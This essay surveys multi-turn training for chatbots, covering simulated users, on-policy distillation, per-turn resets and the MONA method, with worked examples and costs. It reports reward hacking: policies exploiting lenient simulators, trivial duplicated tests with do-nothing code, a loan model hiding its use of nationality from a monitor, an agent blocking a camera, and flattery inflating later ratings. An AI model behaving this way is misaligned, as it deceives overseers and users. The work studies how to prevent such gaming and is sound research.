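Letting the model talk to a simulated user removes one distribution shift but introduces another, because simulated users respond differently from real ones. Wang and colleagues prove the same bound for simulators, with this difference in place of $\varepsilon_i$. A simulator that is off by 5% per turn can therefore distort training by up to 0.75 over five turns, the same limit as for a policy that deviates by 5%.

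Training with a simulated user also restores an incentive that fixed prefixes had removed. The final reward depends on how the user responds to the model, so the model can gain by steering those responses. Getting the user to reveal the answer, for example, is a form of delayed influence. Wang and colleagues found that prompted simulators tended to accept wrong answers or give away the correct one too early, and report that the policy learned to exploit this.

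The poor editing result fits this account. The model trained with the prompted simulator scored 26.1 and wrote about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per conversation, compared with about 3,100 after static training. But a simulator that approves of weak edits could also spoil the training by giving bad feedback, without the model learning to please it, and the scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

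*LOGIGEN* (2026) calls the problem "user-simulator hacking". It compared software agents trained with two versions of one simulated user, one almost deterministic and the other more varied. The agent with the predictable user earned higher rewards in training than the agent with the varied user, but its performance fell when a different model played the user. The agent with the varied user eventually did better in that test.

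The best evidence comes from a study in which Suh and colleagues trained assistants with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. Training with a model instructed to role-play a user raised the reward, but people preferred the trained assistant to the original only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. An assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from what people wrote in WildChat won 58.1% of comparisons with the original. The researchers attribute the weaker result to the role-playing model, which tends to be unrealistically cooperative and predictable. On this explanation, the reward gains failed to transfer to real people, which can happen without the assistant manipulating anyone.

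Results on WildBench, a test built from real conversations, suggest that a little human writing helps. The assistant trained with a model role-playing the user throughout won 55.4% of comparisons with the original assistant. The win rate rose to 59.9% when the role-player took over after a real user's opening message, and to 68.4% with a simulator that had learned from people. Using a larger model for the role-playing made almost no difference.

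### When the teacher loses the thread

Training on contexts that a model wrote itself can also make the training signal worse. The evidence comes from *distillation*, in which a student model learns to match a teacher model's word probabilities. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher provides a target for each word, so the teacher has much the same role as a rater. These experiments have no users for the model to influence, so they are evidence only about the drawbacks of fixed prefixes.

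Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Students Where They Are*, measured how well a teacher could finish maths solutions started by a student. They then trained the teacher to continue such openings, rewarding it for correct final answers.

| Share of the student's solution supplied | Original teacher, % correct | Teacher after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| 50% | 28.9 | 49.9 |
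| 90% | 22.4 | 47.7 |

The original teacher lost more than half its accuracy when continuing from the middle of a student's solution. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the teacher on its own half-finished solutions, so the length of the partial solution may explain part of the drop. Retraining the teacher reversed much of the loss, and students of the retrained teacher averaged 35.3%, compared with 31.5% for students of the original.

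Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, describe the choice of contexts as a trade-off. Let $\rho_t$ be the distribution of contexts used in training at step $t$, and $d_t$ the distribution the student would meet in use. The gap between the training objective and the ideal one is at most

$$\sum_t \Big( 2B\,\mathrm{TV}(d_t, \rho_t) + \mathbb{E}_{\rho_t}[e_t] \Big).$$

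$\mathrm{TV}$ is the share of probability by which the two distributions differ, $B$ is the largest possible loss at one step, and $e_t$ is the error that comes from trusting the teacher in a given context. Training on the student's own contexts makes the first term zero but can make the second large. Training on the teacher's contexts tends to do the opposite.

Prefix replay is a form of fixed-prefix training. The whole prefix comes from a recorded teacher run, and the student writes only the next step. Training samples early steps more often because the student would probably have reached a similar point by itself. The chance of drawing step $t$ is proportional to $0.6^t$, so in a five-step run the first step gets 43% of the training and the last gets 6%.

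In four pairings of student and teacher on maths problems, replay beat on-policy distillation by an average of 0.3 to 2.7 points. On search tasks the two were level, and replay needed no live tools during training. Liao and colleagues attribute the pattern to the teacher's reliability, which they expect to matter most when student and teacher are far apart. The maths results don't fit that expectation neatly, since the gain was 2.1 points with a teacher of the student's own size and 1.4 with a much larger one. Their explanation gets better support from a more direct test, in which replacing the teacher's prefixes with those of a stronger model made the student worse.

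If reward models behave like these teachers, they will be least reliable in the contexts a new policy creates, because they learned from older contexts. Fixed prefixes would then make the scores more accurate, in addition to removing the incentive.

### Mixing the two kinds of context

Some methods combine student and teacher turns in one conversation, which replay doesn't do. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) had a student start repairing a software bug and handed the job to an expert model at a random turn among the first 30. They kept only the runs that passed the software's tests, and trained the student on the expert's part. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug, and the expert then found and fixed it. A smaller student trained on these mixed runs solved 14% more problems, in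 relative terms, than one trained on complete expert runs, and a larger student solved 13% more. Training on runs that the student had written alone could make it much worse, even when every run had succeeded.

In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) choose the handover point more deliberately. The student model writes until the teacher model assigns too low a probability to a step. The teacher then continues from the last sound step. The training text keeps the student's mistake and adds the correction after it, so the student trains on examples of recovery. This improved reasoning scores by about 3% on average.

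In the software experiment, the student's opening supplied the context but received no credit for the result. A model can therefore train on contexts that contain its own mistakes without being rewarded for shaping the conversation. A chatbot developer could get a similar effect by recording conversations with the current model, freezing the transcripts and training only the next reply. The transcripts would include the model's errors, but nothing it learned in that round could change them. The mismatch between the recorded contexts and those the model would now produce would start near zero and grow as training changed the model.

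## What changes when every turn is trained as its own episode?

Frozen transcripts go out of date as the model changes. A *per-turn reset* avoids this by training on live conversations. It ends the episode after each reply, so later ratings don't count towards that reply. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind combined this with a rater who scores each step for its expected future usefulness. In three test environments, their method avoided multi-step tricks that ordinary training produced. The tricks came back when the rater's score depended on watching a frozen model finish the task.

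### Two kinds of reset

"Training every turn as its own episode" can refer to two procedures. In one, a *credit-only reset*, the model holds a whole conversation with a real or simulated user. Training then splits the conversation into one-turn episodes, each with its own context, reply and rating. The second episode's context still contains the first reply and the user's reaction to it.

A *full reset* also replaces the history. The conversation stops after each rating, and the next episode starts from a new user's opening message or a stored conversation.

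In the business-plan example, an honest reply merits a rating of 0.6 and a flattering one merits 0.5, but flattery raises the next rating by 0.3. Suppose the chatbot opens with flattery.

| Training | Credit for the flattering first reply | Possible ratings in the next turn |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings added up | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 | honest 0.9, flattering 0.8 |
| Credit-only reset | 0.5 | honest 0.9, flattering 0.8 |
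| Full reset | 0.5 | honest 0.6, flattering 0.5 (new user) |

An honest opening would earn 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 in the first row and 0.6 in the other two, so both resets make honesty the better opening. Under a credit-only reset, the second turn still has the flattered user and the model still receives the extra 0.3, but it is credited to the second reply, whether that reply is honest or flattering. Under a full reset, the model never receives the extra 0.3.

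The difference also shows up in the mathematics. Let $d_t^{\pi}(x)$ be how often context $x$ comes up at turn $t$ when policy $\pi$ writes the replies, and $r(x,y)$ the rating of reply $y$. The expected total over a conversation is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_t \sum_x d_t^{\pi}(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y),$$

and by the product rule its gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla J = \sum_{t,x} d_t^{\pi}(x) \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla \pi(y \mid x) \;+\; \sum_{t,x} \nabla d_t^{\pi}(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

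The first part improves the replies in whatever contexts arise, while the second makes high-scoring contexts arise more often. A credit-only reset keeps the first part and drops the second. Under a full reset, as with fixed prefixes, the second part is zero. The difference matters if an outer loop also compares whole models by their average ratings, because under a credit-only reset a model's earlier replies can still affect its average by changing which contexts arise.

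The full reset makes training less realistic than the credit-only reset does. If every episode starts from an opening message, the model is never trained on a second reply, and if it starts from a stored conversation, training has the distribution shift that comes with fixed prefixes. A credit-only reset still trains the model in contexts it helped create. The REFUEL paper tested a version that trained only the last reply in the model's own conversations, and it did better late in a conversation than training on stored contexts. Neither reset erases what a returning user remembers.

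### A short-sighted learner and a far-sighted rater

Myopic training also removes foresight that developers want. Suppose the chatbot responds to the business plan by asking who the customers are. The user finds the question mildly annoying and rates it 0.4, but their answer lets the chatbot give advice worth 0.9 in the next turn. The total is 1.3, more than the 1.2 from two ordinary honest replies rated 0.6 each. With a per-turn reset, the chatbot learns not to ask, because the question is compared with an ordinary reply only on its own rating, 0.4 against 0.6.

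Farquhar and colleagues address this with Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action $a$ in situation $s_i$ that maximises the current reward plus the discounted rewards up to the end of the episode at step $T$:

$$r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big].$$

Plain myopic training keeps only $r(s_i,a)$. MONA replaces the discarded sum with an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, and maximises

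$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the *non-myopic approval*. If the overseer expects the question about customers to improve later advice by 0.3, the question scores 0.7 and beats the ordinary reply. Flattery gets no such bonus from an overseer who sees no use in it, even though it would in fact raise the next rating. In practice one person or model can give a single score covering both terms.

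The overseer can use a hand-written rule, human judgement, a trained model or a whole research project to arrive at $r^A$, as long as it doesn't use the actual result of the action.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that maximising the sum of the immediate reward and $r^A$ gives an optimal policy if $r^A$ equals the future reward that the best possible policy would earn after the action. They also prove that if $r^A$ equals what a particular expert would earn, MONA does at least as well as the expert. The agent picks the best single action on the assumption that the expert takes over afterwards, and doing this in every situation can't reduce the total reward below the expert's. Perfect imitation would only match the expert. Both results assume perfect optimisation and exact estimates, so they show that short-sighted training need not produce a weak system, but not that a real overseer's estimates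 would be good enough.

### What the agent has reason to control

The theorem about incentives is based on the paths in a causal diagram from an action to the rewards that count for it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, these paths run through every later state and reward. Under MONA they stop at the current step, so the agent has an incentive to control the state $s_i$, the immediate reward and the approval, but not later states or rewards.

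In the diagram behind the proof, the action can affect $s_i$. For a chatbot, $s_i$ would include the rater's state of mind after reading the reply. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate the source of approval, for instance by making a human expect good results from a bad action. So the theorem covers delayed influence but not immediate influence.

Training every turn as its own episode also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A myopic agent can take the first step of a trick by accident, because that step scores well by itself. The researchers think this is much less dangerous than an agent searching for tricks, since long schemes that look good but are bad should be hard to find by accident. That seems plausible for elaborate schemes, but less reassuring for flattery, which some raters like immediately.

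### Ten copies of one test

The main experiment used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash in two steps. In the first step, it read a programming problem and wrote ten tests, each an input with its correct output. In the second, it wrote code to pass them. A frozen copy of Gemini graded the tests for validity and correctness, but not for whether they covered the problem. The reward for the code was the share of tests it passed, minus 0.002 for each character.

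Farquhar and colleagues gave ordinary training and MONA the same rewards and ran each with ten random seeds. The only difference was whether the reward for the code also counted towards the tests. They treated the grade for the tests as the approval, since good tests matter only for the code that comes later.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was cheating openly. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model called Python's sorting function. Later, the ordinarily trained model wrote code that returned a constant. Its measured reward was higher than the MONA model's, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

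MONA used a credit-only reset here. The program collected complete two-step runs, split them into single steps and trained on each step, so the second step still trained on the tests that the same model had written in the first. Easy tests still made the coding step easier, but the test-writing step received no credit for that.

The trick was so attractive under ordinary training because of the grading rule. Ten copies of one correct test get full marks for quality, so the trick doesn't lower the score in the first step. In the sorting example, the useless program is only 8 characters shorter, which is worth 0.016, but trivial tests are also easier to pass.

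The same rule means that MONA gave the model no incentive to write varied tests either. Its tests stayed reasonably varied because training didn't push it towards trivial ones. If the model had started out writing ten identical tests, the first-step reward would not have discouraged it. An overseer who also judged coverage could have provided that incentive.

The starting point was artificial in another way. Gemini could already solve most of these problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They believe this prompt subtly affected what the model tried during training.

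### Loan decisions that should ignore nationality

The second environment was the loan task from the frozen-model test, but here the same model both rewrote the application and made the decision. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. In the generated data, the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched the "right" answer 70% of the time, and nationality matched it 100% of the time.

A right decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average reward without using nationality is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. Over five seeds, MONA reached roughly that level and ordinary training exceeded it, while the monitor almost never flagged either. To check the cause, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on each application. This sharply reduced the ordinarily trained model's reward but hardly affected MONA's.

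This is cleaner evidence than the coding result, because a model that exceeds the 0.4 ceiling must be using forbidden information. Penalising the behaviour didn't help here. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the outcome was much the same. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, which steered it towards less obvious methods.

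The researchers also tested how much the two steps depended on each other by giving the model's summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini. Early in ordinary training, the copy did nearly as well with them as the trained model did. Later the trained model did better than the copy because it had learned to interpret its own summaries. The early trick therefore needed hardly any coordination between the two steps, and having a different model make the decision wouldn't have prevented it.

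Another environment, in which two agents bid in a series of auctions, produced no useful comparison. Under ordinary training, the agents sometimes tried colluding but always drifted back to competitive bidding, and MONA also led to competitive bidding.

### The camera and the horizon

The third environment is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Each box pushed into the hole earns a reward of 1, each move subtracts 0.01, and the episode ends after 50 moves or as soon as the camera detects a box going in. The developer wants one box in the hole. An agent can get both in by first pushing a box in front of the camera to block its view. This takes extra moves, but the reward for the second box equals the penalty for 100 moves.

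Farquhar and colleagues worked out the best intended behaviour in advance and used its expected future reward as the approval. They could then separately vary how many steps ahead the agent optimised and how much random noise they added to the approval.

- With exact approval and a horizon of one step, the agent delivered a single box. At longer horizons it increasingly learned to block the camera.
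- With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without cheating.
- With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon, though it cheated less than with very noisy approval.

The exact approval nearly gives the agent the solution, since it ranks every move by how well it serves the intended plan, and a one-step agent only has to follow that ranking. The noisy version is better evidence of what a fallible overseer could do, but random errors are less harmful than human errors, which can all lean in the same direction, as when a person consistently overrates confident answers.

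Farquhar and colleagues repeated the comparison with a small neural network. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from their released data. With ordinary training, the network cheated in 91.5% of cases and did what was intended in 7.7%, while with MONA it cheated in none and did what was intended in 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA from a network that always cheated. The network stopped cheating in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch, so MONA doesn't work only by keeping the agent from discovering the trick.

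### Approval that comes from watching

A developer could automate approval by letting a frozen model continue from each action and using the final score as that action's approval. When Farquhar and colleagues did this in the frozen-model loan test, the decisions still came to depend on nationality.

The business-plan example shows why. Suppose a frozen, always honest chatbot writes the second reply, and the first reply's approval is the rating that the second reply receives. A flattering opening then scores $0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4$ and an honest one scores $0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2$. Although the frozen chatbot doesn't flatter or learn, the opening still gets credit for the user's mood, because the approval term puts the later rating back into the training signal.

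The ranking of approval methods by Farquhar and colleagues has six entries, roughly from safest to least safe.

| Where the approval comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Rejects plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the AI continues, without watching it | Misses plans the overseer can't follow |
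| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, does the predicting | May foresee a trick's high score and not mention the trick |
| The overseer actually finishes the task, perhaps in a simulator | The action can nudge the overseer into completing a trick unknowingly |
| The AI finishes the task in a simulator | Excludes only tricks that the simulator can't reproduce |
| The AI finishes the task for real | Identical to ordinary reinforcement learning |

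They expect the second method to be right in many cases and used it in their main experiments. The prediction market shows how outcome information can influence the overseer's approval without anyone running the task. Traders who spotted nationality hidden in a loan summary would bet on a high score, and the overseer would approve the summary without learning why.

This advice is in tension with the shopping experiment in *RLHS*, where showing raters simulated consequences led to better outcomes for customers. Farquhar and colleagues respond that hindsight reduces sycophancy within a single reply but allows tricks that span several replies. They prefer to keep foresight and address sycophancy within single replies by other means. Nobody seems to have tested both problems in one experiment, so a developer who faces both has little evidence to guide the choice.

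Heath began testing different kinds of approval by replacing the exact approval in the camera grid with learned approval. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely a move was to belong to intended behaviour or to cheating, and the difference between their estimates was the reward. In the best run with calibrated classifiers, the agent never cheated, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time.

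That zero is probably weak evidence, and Heath largely agrees. The run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat. Most settings used a single seed. The run is also a flawed test of MONA, because one of the classifiers was trained on examples labelled as cheating. The overseer could therefore already recognise the trick, and MONA's main attraction is that the overseer shouldn't need to.

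### How long is a turn?

The protection applies only between steps, so a developer has to decide what counts as one. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when there is a reward or a response from the environment that the model can react to. They advise making steps as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, but too small for the model to do unacceptable harm in one.

One reply is a natural step for a chatbot that only talks, but it may be far too long for a coding assistant, which can write tests, run them and edit the code many times before it answers the user. If training treats all of this as one turn, the ten-identical-tests trick can happen entirely within that turn, and ending the episode at the reply does not prevent it.

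A developer can also keep the steps short and let training look a few of them ahead. Written so that a horizon of $h = 1$ gives MONA, this version maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i}^{i+h-1} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r^I(s_j, a_j) + r^A_{\text{end}}\Big],$$

where $r^A_{\text{end}}$ is the approval at the end of the window. Farquhar and colleagues call it *M-step myopia*. A discount factor makes later rewards fade gradually, while a window counts the near ones in full and gives those beyond it no direct credit.

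For a chatbot, even a window of two turns is risky. In the business-plan example with $\gamma = 1$, flattery loses 0.1 now and gains 0.3 in the next turn, so with $h = 2$ it increases the return in every turn except the last. Influence that took three turns to have an effect would still go unrewarded. Likewise, when the researchers changed the camera grid so that blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, the agent began to cheat only at longer horizons. But a developer can't set the horizon just below the length of the shortest trick without knowing what that trick is.

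With longer windows, later rewards can also affect earlier replies indirectly. With $h = 2$, the third rating helps to train the second reply, and the second rating helps to train the first. What pleases the user in turn three can therefore affect the first reply, even though the third rating is never directly used to train it. Farquhar and colleagues find this effect hard to predict but think it is probably milder than the effect of optimising the first reply directly for the third rating.

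Looking further ahead doesn't always increase the total reward. In a small constructed decision problem, an agent with a one-step horizon earned 91 and an agent with a two-step horizon earned −91, because the path that looked better over two steps turned out badly on the third step.

### Tricks that fit in one step, and plans nobody foresees

Sycophancy within a single reply remains the obvious gap for chatbots. The coding task had a similar gap, because in the second step the model could have written code that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. MONA does not discourage this. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such tricks are usually easier to detect than ones spread over several steps, and that developers should combine MONA with better ways of evaluating single actions. Their argument is convincing for code that looks up its answers, but flattery is harder to detect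 because the person best placed to notice it often enjoys it.

MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer scoring moves by expected usefulness would have marked it down. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss. In Go, a baffling move that wins must be good, because the rules define winning exactly. But when the reward is only a rough measure of what people want, a baffling plan with a high score may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the measure, and the overseer can't tell which.

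### Ngo's doubts about myopic training

Farquhar and colleagues cite the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who argued in 2020 that myopic training makes supervision harder and has no clear safety benefit. Supervisors have to predict consequences that they could otherwise wait to see. In Go, for example, it is easier to recognise a won game than to judge the value of each move.

Ngo also argued that approval doesn't change what an agent ends up wanting to do. For any approval function $M(s,a)$ there is an ordinary reward,

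$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a'),$$

for which long-sighted training has the same best policy. If the approval reflects long-term usefulness, an agent has to think about the long term to predict it, so training myopically needn't produce a myopic thinker.

The algebra is right, but judging by the business-plan numbers, it also seems to support part of the case for per-turn resets. Take $\gamma = 1$ and let $M$ be the user's ratings. A flattering opening has $R = 0.5 - 0.9 = -0.4$ and an honest one has $R = 0.6 - 0.6 = 0$. If the second reply is honest, $R$ totals 0.5 over both turns after the flattering opening and 0.6 after the honest one, so long-sighted training on $R$ does choose honesty. This happens because $R$ subtracts the whole next rating from the opening's reward, including the 0.3 that flattery added. To build this reward, a developer would have to know how every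 reply affects the next rating, whereas a per-turn reset gets the same result without measuring those effects.

Ngo points out that a model trained one turn at a time can still plan across turns, just as language models learn to write coherent paragraphs although they are trained to predict one word at a time. MONA doesn't inspect or prevent this planning, but it removes a reason for training to reinforce plans that the overseer wouldn't value.

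Ngo's most troubling objection is about manipulation. Suppose a model writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda for AI. To judge how useful the first paragraph is, the supervisor has to imagine the rest of the book. If they imagine it in enough detail, the propaganda may persuade them before the model has written it. If they can't imagine it in that much detail, Ngo doubts that they could guide the model through any plan that depends on details, such as building a rocket.

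This seems too strong as a general claim. Supervisors can often tell that a step is sensible without knowing what will follow, and the camera experiments show an agent learning from quite inaccurate approval. Mistakes in approval may also do less damage than mistakes in a long-term reward. An agent that optimises a flawed reward over many steps will look for the states where the flaw raises its reward most, whereas a harmful plan under MONA needs an overseer, or luck, to favour each of its steps. But the camera experiments used a small grid with randomly perturbed scores, which is far simpler than work on a rocket. We still don't know whether people can give good enough approval for demanding work, and Heath's 11.9% is not evidence either way.

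### Use since 2025

When Farquhar and colleagues released the paper in January 2025, they advised against using MONA on the systems of that time. They thought developers could still detect most reward hacking and patch it before it did serious harm, so the loss of performance wasn't worth it. They made an exception for cases where even rare, disguised failures would be intolerable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. They warned that ordinary training against a weak monitor can favour the failures that the monitor misses.

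Heath's pilot appears to be the only published extension of MONA, and it reanalysed the original neural-network results instead of reproducing them at full scale. No developer appears to have reported using MONA in a product. However, developers commonly credit each reply only with its own score, as Meta did when training its social chatbots. To turn such training into MONA, a developer would mainly have to ask raters to judge how useful a reply will be later in the conversation, without showing them what came next.

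## How many ratings, replies and learners does each design need?

Asking people to rate every reply takes more ratings than asking for one rating at the end of each conversation. The table is for a developer who trains on 1,000 conversations with five chatbot replies each. The first row shows ordinary training on whole conversations, and the other rows show the four designs.

| Training | Ratings | Replies generated | New conversations | Learners |
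|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rating per conversation | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Per-turn reset, history kept | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Decoupled approval | 5,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Fixed prefixes, two replies compared | 5,000 comparisons | 10,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Context swapping, selection every ten turns | 5,000 in all | 5,000 in all | 1,000 | at least 11 |

### Assumptions behind the counts

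The counts assume that each rating comes from one person, is not checked by anyone else, and trains the policy directly. If the developer compared 16 replies per context, as Baldo and colleagues did, 5,000 contexts would need 80,000 scores. At that scale, developers usually use a reward model instead of people to score replies.

Under decoupled approval, users receive 5,000 replies and raters score another 5,000. The developer can skip the extra reply on turns that nobody will rate, so rating one turn in five would take 1,000 ratings and 6,000 replies. The row for fixed prefixes assumes the developer already has 1,000 stored conversations, cuts them before each of the five assistant turns, and samples two replies at every cut.

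Ratings also differ in how much reading they take. One person judging a whole five-turn conversation reads five replies. If a different person judges each turn from a transcript, the five raters read 15 replies in total, because each also reads the earlier replies. Comparing two new replies at every cut of a stored conversation means reading 20.

The figure of 11 learners comes from Krueger and colleagues' rule that the number of learners must exceed the selection interval. If the learners share the 5,000 turns, each trains on about 455 ratings. Giving each learner 5,000 ratings would take 55,000 in total. The rule assumes that a learner returning to a conversation replies to the same user as before. If every conversation ends after five replies and a new user and rater take over, five learners should be enough, since no learner would reply to the same user twice.

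### One score for five replies

Suppose the quality of the five replies in a conversation varies independently and by similar amounts, and that raters make no errors. For any one reply, the other four then account for four fifths of the variation in the conversation's total score. A developer therefore needs five times as many conversations with total scores as with separate scores to measure the effect of flattery at one turn equally well.

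Those extra conversations don't require extra ratings, because 5,000 conversations with one rating each use as many ratings as 1,000 conversations with five. But the 5,000 conversations require 25,000 replies instead of 5,000. Under these assumptions, rating every turn therefore saves generation and users' time.

Rater error changes this because an overall score on the same scale behaves like an average over the five replies, so a reply that is worse by 0.1 lowers it by only 0.02. If random rating error is much larger than the differences in merit, the developer needs 25 times as many conversations, or 25,000 ratings and 125,000 replies.

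*Merit* here leaves out the effects of one reply on another. Those effects make whole-conversation scores harder to interpret. *RTPO* (2026) points out that conversations starting from the same question can be in very different states a few turns later, so a score for the whole conversation mixes the value of a turn with the situation it started from and with chance events afterwards. Long tasks make this worse. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, cites software agents that averaged about 64 turns per task. If each task gets only one score, a low score penalizes a wrong step at turn 3 and the dozens of correct steps after it equally.

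*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, if the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from separate steps, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. The figures above are consistent with this, because 5 and 25 are the number of turns and its square. Polynomial factors may still make learning from outcomes too expensive for a developer who pays for every conversation.

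Raters who score each turn have to predict its consequences, which an overall score already includes. But flattery also raises the overall score through the good mood that follows. Collecting more overall scores measures the combined effect more precisely but doesn't separate the two.

### Measurements of turn-level credit

In an early test on mathematics, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) trained reward models on the same sets of solutions, labelled either step by step or as a whole. It then used each model to pick the best of 500 attempts at each problem. Step labels gave better results at every dataset size. The comparison held the number of solutions equal, but not the number of labels, so it doesn't establish that one step label is more useful than one label for a whole solution.

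More recently, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to search Wikipedia in the first turn and answer a question in the second. They used the same family of update rules for all three.

| What each turn received credit for | Answers exactly right |
|---|---|
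| The answer's score only | 0% |
| The search and answer scores, merged | 33.5% |
| Separate scores for the search and the answer | 50.1% |

When only the answer earned a reward, the model stopped using the search tool. The other two versions searched about equally well, scoring 0.372 and 0.393 out of 0.5. Most of the improvement therefore came in the answering turn, probably because the quality of the search no longer affected the credit for the answer.

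The 50.1% shows the value of separating the scores while still giving the search some credit for the answer. A per-turn reset removes that credit, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of a reset.

The benefit was much smaller with PPO, an update rule that trains a second network to predict future reward at each point in the text. In tasks of up to four turns, with a language model scoring each turn, separate scores gave an average of 44.7% correct over seven question sets, compared with 43.2% using only the answer's score and 42.9% using merged scores. Wei and colleagues took the last figure from earlier work. PPO's predictions already help separate one turn's contribution from another's, which may explain why separate scores added so little.

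Wei and colleagues also split each run into single turns and trained on every turn as an independent item, which is closer to a per-turn reset. Accuracy with separate scores fell from 44.7% to 29.3%, and the model often did well on the intermediate scores but badly on the final answer. This is a reason to be wary of per-turn ratings that don't predict final success. But myopia can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell, from 43.2% to 33.5%, when the rewards for the split-up turns came from the final answer.

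### The price of a fair comparison

The best way to compare two replies is to start both from the same context. Wei and colleagues did this by sampling several searches for each question, which takes little compute in a two-turn task. In longer tasks, their method samples $G$ alternatives at each turn except the last, so $K$ turns require $G^{K-1}$ complete runs. A five-turn conversation needs 16 runs from each opening message with two alternatives per turn, and 65,536 runs with 16 alternatives.

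REFUEL, Gao and colleagues' method, avoids this growth by branching at one random turn and finishing the conversation twice. For 1,000 five-turn conversations, this takes 2,000 overall scores and about 8,000 replies, since the second branch adds three replies on average. Branching once at every turn would take 6,000 scores and 20,000 replies. Subtracting one score from the other reduces noise. But both scores include any effect on the user's mood, so the method also detects flattery that raises the score more efficiently.

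Other methods work out a score for each turn from a single overall score. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to do this for maths tutoring, document writing and medical recommendations. Training converged better than with existing methods.

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) instead had a language model divide each conversation's rating among one speaker's remarks. After video conversations averaging 31 minutes, human participants rated how positive they had felt. The language model read the transcript and, in another version, also received descriptions of the listener's face and voice. Human evaluators preferred the conversations of chatbots trained on the resulting scores, though each method had only one training run. The paper concludes that detailed human feedback is unnecessary.

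That conclusion is risky where flattery is the concern. Listeners were surveyed on how good they felt, so a compliment that made them smile should receive a large share of the score. The method requires 4,000 fewer ratings in the example of 1,000 conversations, but it doesn't independently assess whether the compliment was deserved.

A transcript may not contain enough information to divide the score. Zhang proves this with an example, adapted here to conversation. Suppose a human adviser can see which clients are cheerful, flatters only those, and gets the top rating from everyone. The cheerful clients might have given a low rating without the flattery. Or they might have given the top rating anyway, and the others would have resented being flattered. Flattery helps on average in the first case and does harm in the second, but the transcripts and ratings are identical. Learning from logged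 human replies has this problem, but sampling a chatbot's different replies to the same context still gives a fair comparison, because a chatbot that sees only the transcript can't match its flattery to a hidden mood.

### The noise that decoupling leaves

Decoupled approval still leaves noise in each update. The business-plan example shows how many ratings it takes to average out that noise when the merits are 0.6 and 0.5, the bonus is 0.3 and the policy flatters half the time.

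The average rating is 0.70. Training can subtract this *baseline* from every rating without changing the average update, because a constant cancels as the bonus does. Multiplying each adjusted rating by the score function, which has magnitude 0.5, gives the push towards honesty.

| Sent | Rated | Rating minus 0.70 | Push towards honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| honest | honest | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| honest | flattering | −0.20 | +0.10 |
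| flattering | honest | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| flattering | flattering | +0.10 | −0.05 |

The average push is 0.025, the same as without the baseline. Each push differs from that average by exactly 0.075, so the standard deviation is 0.075. After $n$ ratings the standard error is $0.075/\sqrt{n}$, and 36 ratings reduce it to 0.0125, half the average push. Without the baseline, the same precision would take 820 ratings.

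In general, if the replies differ in merit by $g$ and flattery adds a bonus $B$, the average push is $g/4$ and the standard deviation is $B/4$. The number of ratings needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{B/4}{g/8}\right)^2 = 4\left(\frac{B}{g}\right)^2.$$

A bonus of 3 therefore needs 3,600 ratings. The cancellation proof holds for a bonus of any size, but a large bonus can require too many ratings for the method to be practical. Halving the difference in merit also quadruples the number of ratings.

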